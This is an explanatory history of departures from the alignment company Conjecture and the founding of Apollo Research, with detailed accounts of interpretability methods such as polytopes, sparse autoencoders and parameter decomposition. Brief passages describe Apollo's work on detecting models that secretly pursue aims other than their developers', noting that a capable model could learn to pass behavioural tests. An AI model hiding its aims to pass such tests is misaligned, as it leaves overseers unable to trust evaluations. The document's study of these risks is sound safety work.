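# Departures from Conjecture and the founding of Apollo Research

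## What Conjecture's researchers worked on before the departures

Conjecture was a London company that researched AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend. Its founders were Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. It published most of its best-known research in 2022. The people behind that research began to leave late that year, and three of them joined the starting team of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that Marius Hobbhahn announced in May 2023.

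Conjecture started in March 2022 with its three founders and five early employees. Most of them came from EleutherAI, an online research community founded in 2020 that built open language models. *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (Conjecture, 2022) described the company as a for-profit that would sell products to pay for alignment research, with the founders keeping complete control. Its backers included former GitHub head Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It raised about $10 million in 2022.

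Conjecture's researchers worked in three teams. The interpretability team studied the internal workings of neural networks. Black and Lee Sharkey shared first authorship of its long paper on polytopes, and Sharkey then led a report on sparse autoencoders with Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. The conceptual team looked for better ways to think about language models, and its main author was janus, a pseudonym shared by two people. The epistemology team studied how alignment researchers acquire knowledge. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, an index of the company's posts, credits the team's essay on unchecked assumptions in the field to Adam Shimi, who also ran an incubator called Refine.

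### Superposition and the polytope paper

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. The single neuron is the natural part to start with, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses, metal poles and maybe boats. A neuron they picked from the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists and also to words such as "small" and "tired".

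Nine days before Conjecture posted that paper in September 2022, a group mostly at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated one way polysemanticity can arise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature (some property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout) as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers its neurons put out. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

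For example, suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features. Its activations are a point in a plane, and each feature has a direction in that plane. The three directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, the layer is at (1, 0). A later layer reads the features by projecting this point onto each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference. A ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, changes the result to 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If the first two features are active together, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5, 0, so each appears at half its strength. If all three are active, they cancel and all three readings are 0.

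So the arrangement helps only when features are sparse, meaning they are seldom active at the same time. It also makes neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron here carries a share of all three features. Elhage and colleagues found this dependence on sparsity when they trained small networks on five features in two dimensions. The network represented only the two most important features when features were often active, but more than two when they were rarely active. The researchers thought it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks.

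Black and colleagues objected that a description in terms of directions leaves out the ReLU, without which the trick fails. In a linear network, scaling up an activation vector would not change the network's answer. But when they scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network's answer changed to cheetah. Directions therefore keep their meaning only within some range of activation sizes, and the directions alone don't determine that range.

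They proposed a different unit, the polytope. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and a flat boundary through the space of inputs separates the two states. Two neurons cut the space into four regions, and a whole network cuts it into an enormous number of convex regions, called polytopes. Inside one polytope no neuron switches, so the network there reduces to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. Each polytope has a "spline code", a string of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. The number of digits that differ between two inputs' codes roughly measures how differently the network treats them. On this view, a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes in which the network behaves similarly.

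The experiments gave this view mixed support. Clusters of nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT2-small mostly had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state, and so did clusters of spline codes. But directions that the team extracted from GPT2-small with a standard factorisation method also mostly had a single meaning, as the older view would predict. The team also predicted more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They found a small difference of this kind in the trained network and none in an untrained one. Their last prediction was that a network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. When they shrank an activation vector, it did run into a dense shell of boundaries, but when they enlarged it, the answer often changed in regions with few boundaries.

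Black and colleagues were not sure whether the gains outweighed the drawbacks. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the researchers had no method for turning polytopes into features that a person could understand one at a time.

### "Simulators" and Refine

The conceptual team's main product, janus's *Simulators* (2022), appeared in the same month. It argued that GPT, a model trained to predict text, is a simulator rather than an agent with a goal of its own, and that the characters in its text are simulacra. A simulacrum can plan and pursue aims that the model does not have, much as a person can have plans though the laws of physics governing that person have none. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. In Astral Codex Ten's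 *Janus' Simulators*, Scott Alexander contrasted janus's account of GPT as a simulator with three older AI designs that theorists had spent the 2010s comparing: agents, which pursue a goal unprompted; genies, which follow orders; and oracles, which answer questions.

Refine was an attempt to bring new ideas into alignment research by recruiting new people. Shimi took on five participants in 2022 and tried to help each develop a separate research agenda. Conjecture had argued that alignment needed far more conceptual approaches, and that the available mentoring steered newcomers towards the few that existed. Most of the five valued the programme mainly for immersing them in the field. It did not produce the radically different agendas it was meant to, and Shimi wrote in November 2022 that no second cohort was planned.

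### The retrospective of November 2022

By then the company had assessed nearly all of this work. In *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They looked for interpretability results that gave researchers "affordances", concrete things they could not do before. They found that polytopes offered none and called their practical use negligible. "Simulators" had taken months and was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about GPT did not find it helpful. In their view, the epistemology work had mostly pointed to the hard problem without making progress on it.

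The researchers set a severe standard by measuring eight months of work by a new company against the whole task of solving alignment within a few years, and it is hard to think of a research group that would have met it. Their criticisms of their own methods are more informative. They said they had spent too long polishing the polytope paper, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly because they thought polish would impress funders. They also said they had shaped their research to suit those funders for several months, which slowed it down.

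Conjecture promised to shorten its research cycles and publish faster, with less polish, a change that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda strongly welcomed in a comment. It said its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. Because money was limited, it also planned to replace its broad portfolio of research bets with one unifying agenda, and it had begun to build a product team.

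### The sparse autoencoder report

The retrospective's verdict does not cover the most consequential result of the quicker approach, which came three weeks later, on 13 December. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) asked whether one can unpack features that a network has stored in superposition. Many of the best-known extraction methods cannot do this, because they find at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

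A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. It takes in a vector *x* of *h* activations and computes *J* feature strengths, *c* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*). It then multiplies *c* by a "dictionary" *D*, a matrix whose *J* columns are the candidate feature directions, each of length one. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to make this loss small:

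*L* = (1/*h*) ‖*x* − *Dc*‖² + (*α*/*J*) ‖*c*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a coefficient *α*. It pushes most of the strengths to zero. In the example of three features in a plane, points that come from one feature at a time lie along three rays. The dictionary with the lowest loss for these points has one column along each ray, and those columns are the true features.

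To test whether this works on a larger scale, the three researchers made a dataset with known features. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, one for each feature, and built each data point from about five of them, at strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers then matched each true direction to the most similar column of the learned dictionary and averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. An average of 1 would mean perfect recovery.

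The autoencoder recovered the true features when the penalty *α* was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, to the authors' "slight surprise". It still recovered almost all of them with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary. Good reconstruction alone would not have shown that the features were correct, because with too small a penalty the autoencoder reconstructed the data well using the wrong features.

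The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues devised three indirect signs that a dictionary had found them. The first was the appearance of dead dictionary elements, which never activate and which appear when the dictionary is too large or the penalty too high. The second was a plateau in the losses as the penalty rises. The third was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which they reasoned would be unlikely unless the dictionaries had found the true features, since there are many ways to get them wrong. On the toy data, all three signs indicated roughly the right settings.

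They then turned to a six-layer language model of 31 million parameters that they had trained themselves, and the signs were quite different. No dead elements appeared even in a dictionary of 102,400 entries, and the similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. They could not tell whether they had found the model's features. The dictionaries may have been too small, the training too short or the data too noisy, or a feature in a real model may be a spread of directions rather than a single one. They estimated, with heavy caveats, that a model whose internal stream has 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features in superposition. If that was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. They had begun to find the idea of building models without superposition more attractive.

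Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure, because readers made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the language-model autoencoders had not trained for long enough. Dividing the penalty by *J* was also a mistake, since it weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew. The L1 term also makes an autoencoder's feature activations too small. A commenter on the report gave the example of an autoencoder with one feature that must reproduce the number 2. If its loss is (2 − *x*)² + |*x*|, where *x* is its output, the loss is lowest when *x* is 1.5.

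*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated the toy result in June 2023 and released open code, whereas the original code was proprietary. The result on language models took more work. In January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried a far smaller model, with only 64 neurons in the layer they examined, and its plots came much closer to those from the toy data (*Minor sparse coding update*).

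### Secrecy and the turn to Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture's published work shows only part of what its researchers did. From the start, the company disclosed nothing by default, and in July 2022 it published an infohazard policy that applied to every employee. An infohazard is information that can cause harm if it spreads, in this case mainly insights that would make AI systems more capable. The policy classed each project as secret (open only to named individuals), private (open to named groups) or public.

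Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* limited who knew about secret projects, on the grounds that a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The members of a secret project could agree in writing to share particular facts more widely, and the policy treated any other disclosure as a breach. Leahy, the chief executive, acted as coordinator and had access to everything. Other staff might not know that a project existed.

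Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm, replaced the three early lines of research. It was a plan to build bounded AI systems that follow human-like steps of reasoning. Leahy and Alfour set it out on 25 February 2023 in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Their goal was "predictably boundable systems", which they thought were far easier to achieve than a fully aligned general intelligence and a useful step towards one. With the same caution, they withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could.

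A year later, Leahy (2024) described the approach more fully in *Conjecture: 2 Years*. The company broke cognitive tasks into basic building blocks, used language models and ordinary software together to perform each block without error, and then combined the blocks into larger tasks. Leahy wrote that the system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but if given ten simple tasks in order, it would do all ten every time. This reliability was an aim, and Leahy gave no measurements to support it.

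Leahy dated the first ideas for CoEm to late summer 2022, around the time the polytope paper and "Simulators" came out. Conjecture shifted to CoEm gradually. In November 2022 the company still expected mechanistic interpretability to be part of its unified agenda, and the sparse autoencoder report came out in December. By February 2024 the company was "all in on CoEm", and Leahy listed interpretability and simulators among the things it had tried during many months of dead ends.

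## Who left Conjecture, when, and what is known of why

The departures began before Conjecture announced Cognitive Emulation and before Apollo Research existed. The two people who wrote as janus left in late 2022, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a critique of the company that two anonymous writers posted on 12 June 2023. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge moved to Apollo in the spring of 2023. Sid Black, one of Conjecture's three co-founders, gave up his board seat in December 2023.

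The critics were hostile to Conjecture, but they sent the company a draft of their post before publishing it. Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece". In their reply, they complained of inaccuracies but did not dispute the account of who had left. A reader who admired "Simulators" had also noticed that its authors and Conjecture had parted ways.

| Person | Role at Conjecture | Left | Next known post | Present post | Kind of evidence |
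|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| janus (two people) | Main author of the conceptual team | Late 2022 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Third party |
| Beren Millidge | Head of research | May 2023 | Co-founder, Apollo Research | Chief scientist, Zyphra | Own statement; employer's announcement |
| Lee Sharkey | Research engineer | About May 2023 | Co-founder, Apollo Research | Principal investigator, Goodfire | Own statement; employer's announcement; third party |
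| Dan Braun | Research engineer | By 30 May 2023 | Lead engineer, Apollo Research | Not confirmed | Own statement; employer's announcement |
| Adam Shimi | Epistemology researcher, head of Refine | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Third party |
| Sid Black | Co-founder and director | 20 December 2023 (as director) | UK AI Security Institute | Research engineer, UK AI Security Institute | Company register; employer's page; third party |

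### janus and Adam Shimi

No reason for janus's exit is on record. The verdict that Conjecture's leaders gave on janus's "Simulators" in November 2022 may have prompted it, but the exit is dated only to "late 2022", so janus may already have decided to leave by then. The critics, who disliked most of Conjecture's research, thought "Simulators" was among the work that other AI safety researchers had received best.

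There is even less evidence about Shimi, who may still have worked at Conjecture in June 2023. The critics wrote that Shimi, who had run the incubator Refine, was "now pursuing different projects". This may mean only that he had stopped running Refine, since they mentioned him in their account of the incubator and named janus and Sharkey in a separate passage about people who had left the company. His reason for leaving is not on record either.

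### The interpretability researchers

Millidge's dates are the firmest, because they come from his own CV. He was Conjecture's head of research from September 2022 to May 2023, managing four full-time researchers and two interns in work mainly on the interpretability of large language models. He then became one of Apollo Research's four co-founders and helped with its first fundraising and hiring, but left after about two months to start Zyphra, a company in Palo Alto. Apollo said in its launch announcement that he had "left on good terms to pursue a different opportunity".

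Millidge's exit from Conjecture was not yet widely known when the critique appeared. The critics complained that the company had no senior technical expert, and one reader responded by naming Millidge. A later commenter said he had just left and took this as a bad sign about staff turnover.

Sharkey's departure date is known less precisely. A paper of his from early May 2023 still listed Conjecture as his affiliation, with a company email address next to a personal one. On 30 May, Apollo announced him as its research and strategy lead. He may have left Conjecture shortly before the paper came out, since researchers often list the place where they did the work.

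Sharkey stayed at Apollo for about two years. In June 2025, Filan (2025) introduced him in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* as a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had recently left Apollo. Sharkey's LessWrong profile lists the same two employers. He is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, according to *Lee Sharkey*, his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

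Braun joined Apollo as lead engineer. He had left Conjecture by the announcement of 30 May, but the exact day is not on record.

### Sid Black

Black stopped being a director more than half a year later, on 20 December 2023, according to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a copy of the official company record. That left Leahy as the only director. Black may have stopped working at the company before or after that date.

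Sid Black went on to the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. MATS's page on him describes him as a research scientist there who builds autonomy evaluations, which test what an AI agent can do without human help. The page uses the institute's older name, the AI Safety Institute, which the government dropped in February 2025, so he had probably joined by then. The institute's own page on him lists him as a research engineer. He has more recently published work with its Model Transparency team.

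There is no public record of Black giving a reason for leaving. At Conjecture he had worked on interpretability, language model evaluation and programming agents, and he continued to work on related subjects at the institute. Leahy and Alfour signed the post that introduced Cognitive Emulation and Black did not, so perhaps he was less attached to the new plan than they were. But this is weak evidence, and he remained a director for ten months after the post appeared.

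### What kind of exit each one was

Sharkey and Braun left to pursue a rival agenda. Apollo focused on interpretability and on testing models for deception, while Conjecture focused on building a new kind of system. When researchers leave in this way, a company loses their projects as well as their labour, because they take with them the knowledge needed to continue the work. Millidge's exit looked the same in May 2023, but by July he had moved to a company that develops language models. The wish to continue his interpretability research therefore explains only the first of his two moves.

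Black's departure was different because he was a co-founder and one of the few people with a formal say in the company's direction. He did not join a competitor or start an offshoot.

A departure does a company much less harm when the person moves to an allied organisation and keeps working towards the same ends, since the two can still cooperate. Shimi's exit may have been of this kind, but it is impossible to tell without a confirmed destination. It is impossible to classify janus's exit for the same reason.

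### Whether Cognitive Emulation drove the researchers away

The critics wrote that many of the interpretability researchers left "after Conjecture's pivot towards cognitive emulation" (CoEm). They did not say that the pivot was the reason, though that is the common explanation.

It is hard to infer why people left from when they left, because Conjecture's pivot was gradual and has no single date. Almost anyone who left between the autumn of 2022 and early 2024 left after some stage of it. Janus left before the company published the plan, but possibly after it had begun to change course.

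Sharkey and Braun may have left Conjecture because they wanted to continue their work on superposition and the company was losing interest in it. The best evidence for this explanation is that they went to Apollo, which planned to continue work on an existing approach to the problem, while Conjecture was concentrating its limited money on something else.

Conjecture was still doing interpretability research when it announced CoEm in February 2023. Sharkey and colleagues were working on their sparse autoencoder follow-up around then. In early May, Sharkey published *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), which proposes a change to the layers that hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters.

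In the standard design, such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function such as the ReLU. To know which neurons the ReLU will leave on, a researcher has to run the input through the layer. The weights alone do not explain how the layer builds its output. A bilinear layer has no ReLU. It multiplies the input *x* by two different matrices and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry:

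(*W*₁*x*) ⊙ (*W*₂*x*)

For example, suppose a neuron's weights are (1, 2) in the first matrix and (3, −1) in the second. For an input (*a*, *b*), its output is (*a* + 2*b*)(3*a* − *b*), which equals 3*a*² + 5*ab* − 2*b*². The weights determine the coefficients 3, 5 and −2, which stay the same for every input. In earlier tests on models of about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers performed at least as well as ReLU layers of the same size. Sharkey hoped that researchers could understand a huge number of features by studying the smaller set of parts that bilinear layers use to build them. He called this section of the paper speculative.

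Sharkey was thus able to pursue his own research under Conjecture's name for some months after the company had chosen a different research direction, but this does not show that he expected to continue for much longer.

Apollo also had its own attractions, including the chance to shape a new organisation. Apollo Research said its starting team was unusually large because many members had worked together before and all agreed on the agenda. Sharkey went from research engineer to vice-president, and Braun from research engineer to lead engineer. About half of the agenda was behavioural evaluations (tests of what a model does), which had not been part of their published work at Conjecture, so they were doing more than continuing an existing project.

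None of the three has publicly given a reason for leaving Conjecture. Millidge's CV lists the founding of Zyphra as his reason for leaving Apollo, but lists no reason for leaving Conjecture. Looking back on the sparse autoencoder report, Sharkey later defended Conjecture's then policy of publishing quick, rough results and thought some of the criticism it attracted was undeserved. He did not publicly express unhappiness with how the company had done research in late 2022.

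A comment on the critique comes closest to an inside view. The critics addressed its writer as Marius, apparently Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started Apollo with the three former Conjecture researchers. He had spoken to current and former staff, and he defended the company at length. He thought the critics were overconfident and that it was unfair to judge quick exploratory reports as if they were conference papers. But he also criticized Conjecture himself, mainly for its leadership style and for working on CoEm, which he thought was not the most effective thing it could be doing. His new colleagues may have agreed with him, though he did not claim to speak for them.

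### The failed funding round and the growth of product work

A shortage of money is another possible reason for the departures. The critics reported that Conjecture had tried to raise a Series B, a later and usually larger round of investment, to become an alignment research organisation. It sought the money from investors close to effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much of AI safety research. The round "largely failed", and Conjecture turned more towards venture capital. The critics also thought a lack of funds was the main reason the company's growth slowed in 2023.

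They gave no figures or date for the round. Conjecture's leaders did not address it in their reply, but they confirmed that in August 2022 they had discussed their plans with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, and with about 15 people who helped distribute its grants. The claim is plausible because in November 2022 the company itself wrote that limited money was a reason for narrowing its research.

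Conjecture did not run out of cash, however. The changes Endole reports for 2024 imply that the company had about £7.7 million in the bank and owed about £21 million at the end of 2023. Over the next year its debts almost disappeared while its cash fell by only £4.8 million, so most of the debt was probably investors' money that converted into shares. If so, Conjecture did find substantial funding, but from investors in a company rather than donors to a research group. These figures don't show how secure its finances looked to a researcher in the spring of 2023.

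Investors of this kind expect a return, and Conjecture was by then putting more effort into products. It released Verbalize, an automatic transcription tool, in early 2023. The critics estimated that about a third of the team was developing products, or around seven of at least 22 people. This could have discouraged people who had joined to do research, but Conjecture had been open from the start about its plan to sell products. No one who left is on record as objecting to that plan.

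These explanations are hard to separate because the shortage of money contributed to the others. It gave Conjecture a reason to choose one research agenda instead of several, and it made products and venture capital more important. The change of agenda probably influenced Sharkey and Braun, since they moved to a place where they could continue the research that Conjecture was giving up. The evidence that it influenced Millidge is weaker, and there is too little evidence to say whether it influenced janus, Shimi or Black.

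## Whether Apollo Research was a spinout, and what became of the interpretability work

A spinout is a new organisation that a parent sets up by handing over staff, property or money, usually in return for a stake. Employees who leave to found their own organisation may continue the same work, but their old employer did not choose to create it and owns no part of it. Apollo Research could be mistaken for a spinout because three Conjecture researchers joined its starting team around the time they left.

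The public evidence suggests that Apollo Research was not a spinout of Conjecture. Its leader, Marius Hobbhahn, had not worked at Conjecture. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning it held Apollo's money and gave it charitable status in the United States. When Apollo announced itself in May 2023, it named this sponsor and did not mention Conjecture. There is no sign that Conjecture gave Apollo money or property, or took a stake in it.

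Apollo already had some starter funding in May 2023 but did not name the donors. It is also unknown whether Conjecture agreed to the moves or let the researchers take unpublished results with them. Permission could have mattered because Conjecture had proprietary code and an infohazard policy. But the researchers could continue without the old code, because their main results were public.

### The starting team and its plans

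Apollo listed eight starting members. Hobbhahn was director and chief executive, Chris Akin was chief operating officer, Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, and Dan Braun was lead engineer. Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer were research scientists, though Scheurer was not due to start for a few months. The eighth was Beren Millidge, whose entry Apollo struck out after he left. Of the other seven, only Sharkey and Braun came from Conjecture, but they had disproportionate influence because they led the research and the engineering.

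The new organisation estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year, and it did not plan to hire until it had closed the gap. Money soon came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700.

Apollo wanted to detect deception, meaning a model that appears to share its developers' aims but secretly does not. It divided its agenda between interpretability and behavioural evaluations because interpretability did not yet work well enough to use on the strongest models, whereas behavioural tests could start at once. Apollo did not expect behavioural tests to be enough for long, since a sufficiently capable model could learn to pass all of them, so it hoped to combine the two eventually.

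Part of the interpretability plan was to continue "an existing approach" to superposition. In its first annual report, Apollo Research (2024) described its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as following on from its members' earlier work. So a line of research passed from Conjecture to Apollo, although Conjecture did not set Apollo up.

### Testing sparse autoencoders on language models

The SAE report of December 2022 left open whether the method finds real features in a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gave a clearer result. Sharkey supervised the project through MATS and was the only author from Apollo.

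The team trained SAEs on two small open models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They also dropped the division by dictionary size that had weakened the sparsity penalty in the earlier report. To judge the features, they had a language model read passages that activated each one, write a short description of it, and use that description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. One feature, which the model described as the letter "W" and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so that description failed to predict the feature's activity.

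In the early layers of the smaller model, SAE features scored far higher on average than individual neurons or the directions that older methods found. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. SAEs may work less well there, or the scores may be inaccurate because they don't account for a feature's effect on the model's output.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features influenced the model's answers. They gave the larger model a sentence in which Alice hands a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They then replaced some feature values with those from a version of the sentence that had "Vanessa" instead of "Bob". Moving the model's predictions towards the second version took fewer replacements with these features than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard older method.

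### Training on what the network uses

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately while representing things that the network barely uses. Suppose a layer's activations are (10, 1) and later layers don't use the first number. Leaving out the first adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the second adds only 1. Ordinary training therefore pushes the SAE to represent the first number, even though it has no effect on the network's output.

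Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the training target to avoid this. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the network, and compared its predictions with the original ones. Their loss was

*L* = KL(*ŷ*, *y*) + *φ*‖*c*‖₁

where *y* is the network's original prediction, *ŷ* is its prediction with the SAE in place, and KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term is the familiar penalty on the feature strengths *c*, with *φ* as its coefficient.

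They compared SAEs that harmed GPT2-small's predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary SAE used about 69 features at a time, and the end-to-end SAE about 28. But the end-to-end SAE changed the activations in later layers much more, so the network may have been reaching the same answer through different computations. When they added a penalty for such changes, the SAE used about 37 features and the later activations stayed much closer to the originals. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

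Apollo was also trying to develop a new interpretability framework, but the results were mostly negative. It concluded that it had moved to large models before it understood the small ones well enough. For its first six months, Apollo kept its interpretability work private because it feared the research could help others build more capable AI. Conjecture had worried about the same thing. Apollo later found that the lack of outside feedback had hurt its work more than it expected, and planned to be more open.

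### From activations to parameters

By the end of 2024, Apollo's researchers doubted that better training would be enough to fix SAEs. SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations into different features, so it is unclear which features are the basic units. SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained and do not explain why related features point in similar directions. Sharkey suggested to Filan that the features for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen, for example, point in similar directions because the network later performs some "German" computation on all of them. An SAE finds the features but not that computation, which is in the network's parameters.

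Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore decomposed the parameters themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of components. The components must meet three conditions:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
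- Each is as simple as possible, which here means that its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction.

The earlier example of three features in a plane shows what such a decomposition looks like. The weights that put the features there form a matrix with three columns: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The natural components are three matrices, each with one of these columns and zeros elsewhere. They add up to the original matrix, each has rank one, and one is enough when a single feature is active, because the network then uses only that feature's column. A standard matrix factorisation would find at most two components, because the matrix has only two rows.

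To find the components, APD runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It keeps the *k* most influential components, runs the network again with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output.

Braun and colleagues tried this on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. In a network with five features in two dimensions, the learned columns pointed almost exactly the right way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, and APD found a component for each function. It also worked when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers, though more components then mixed two functions.

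APD was too computationally demanding for real models because every component was as large as the whole network. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and the user had to choose *k* in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A 768 by 3,072 matrix contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one piece can be stored as 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

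The new method also replaced the gradient estimates and the choice of *k*. A small trained network predicts how important each piece is for a given input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 stays intact, while a piece with *g* = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training pushes *g* down but also requires the output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are. A piece can therefore get a low *g* only if the network can do without it. This recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks, and in two harder ones where APD struggled.

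### Where parameter decomposition stands in 2026

In June 2025, Sharkey guessed that a version for larger models would take between three months and three years. Ten months later, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text. They did not decompose the matrices that convert words to and from activations, and those matrices hold more than half of the model's parameters.

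The main change was a stricter test of which pieces matter. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they may look unimportant, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. When there are thousands of pieces, random sampling can miss the combinations whose removal does the most damage, so the new method searches for them.

The results are promising, but the decomposition is far from exact. The original model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.71. With only the important pieces, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached that range after only about 8% to 12% of its training. A short search for damaging combinations changed the model's predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but a search 16 times longer changed them drastically (40.2).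 Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition has to withstand every such search, but they expect a much more robust one is possible.

They also compared the method with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a layer's computation. With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition preserved more of the model's performance for a given number of active components. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same objectives, although parameter decomposition coped better with objectives it had not been trained on. It can also separate computations shared by several attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, which has been difficult with earlier methods. In one demonstration, the researchers changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single component by hand.

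Parameter decomposition can describe much of a small language model, but it cannot yet be used to check the strongest ones. Some researchers also doubt that such a complete account is the right goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why the team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. He pointed to work by Anthropic in which adding a simple direction to a model's activations was more effective than complex methods. He wanted researchers to prove their methods on concrete safety tasks, and the emoticon edit is far from such a task. The case for continuing is that a tool that works on today's models may fail in new situations if nobody understands the underlying computation.

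### The move to Goodfire

The researchers had left Apollo by the time they began applying their methods to language models. In January 2025, Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq published APD as Apollo employees. By June, all three were at Goodfire, and Bushnaq and Braun noted that they had done most of the work on the stochastic method at Apollo. All three still listed Goodfire as their affiliation in April 2026.

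Money may have been one reason. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) said that Apollo still lacked long-term commitments of at least $1 million a year from philanthropists and wanted to make its salaries less uncompetitive. Apollo was also looking for a large funder for interpretability. Goodfire has had much more to spend. Its *Our Series B* announced a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion. There was also a personal connection, since Tom McGrath, an official adviser to Apollo from April 2024, is now a colleague of the three at Goodfire, but none of this establishes why they moved.

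In December 2024 Apollo hoped to enlarge its interpretability team and become a centre for such research outside the big AI companies. But Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, and none for interpretability. Apollo Research's job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* lists Nix Goldowsky-Dill, who had worked on the end-to-end SAEs, as a member of the evaluations team. Apollo has not announced that it closed the interpretability team, and it may still examine models' internals in other projects. However, its fundamental interpretability research, which it had gained when researchers left Conjecture, appears to have ended two years later, after the three left.

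### Apollo as a public benefit corporation

Apollo did eventually spin out, but from its charitable sponsor. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to also pursue a stated public purpose. The new company bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price based on an outside valuation.

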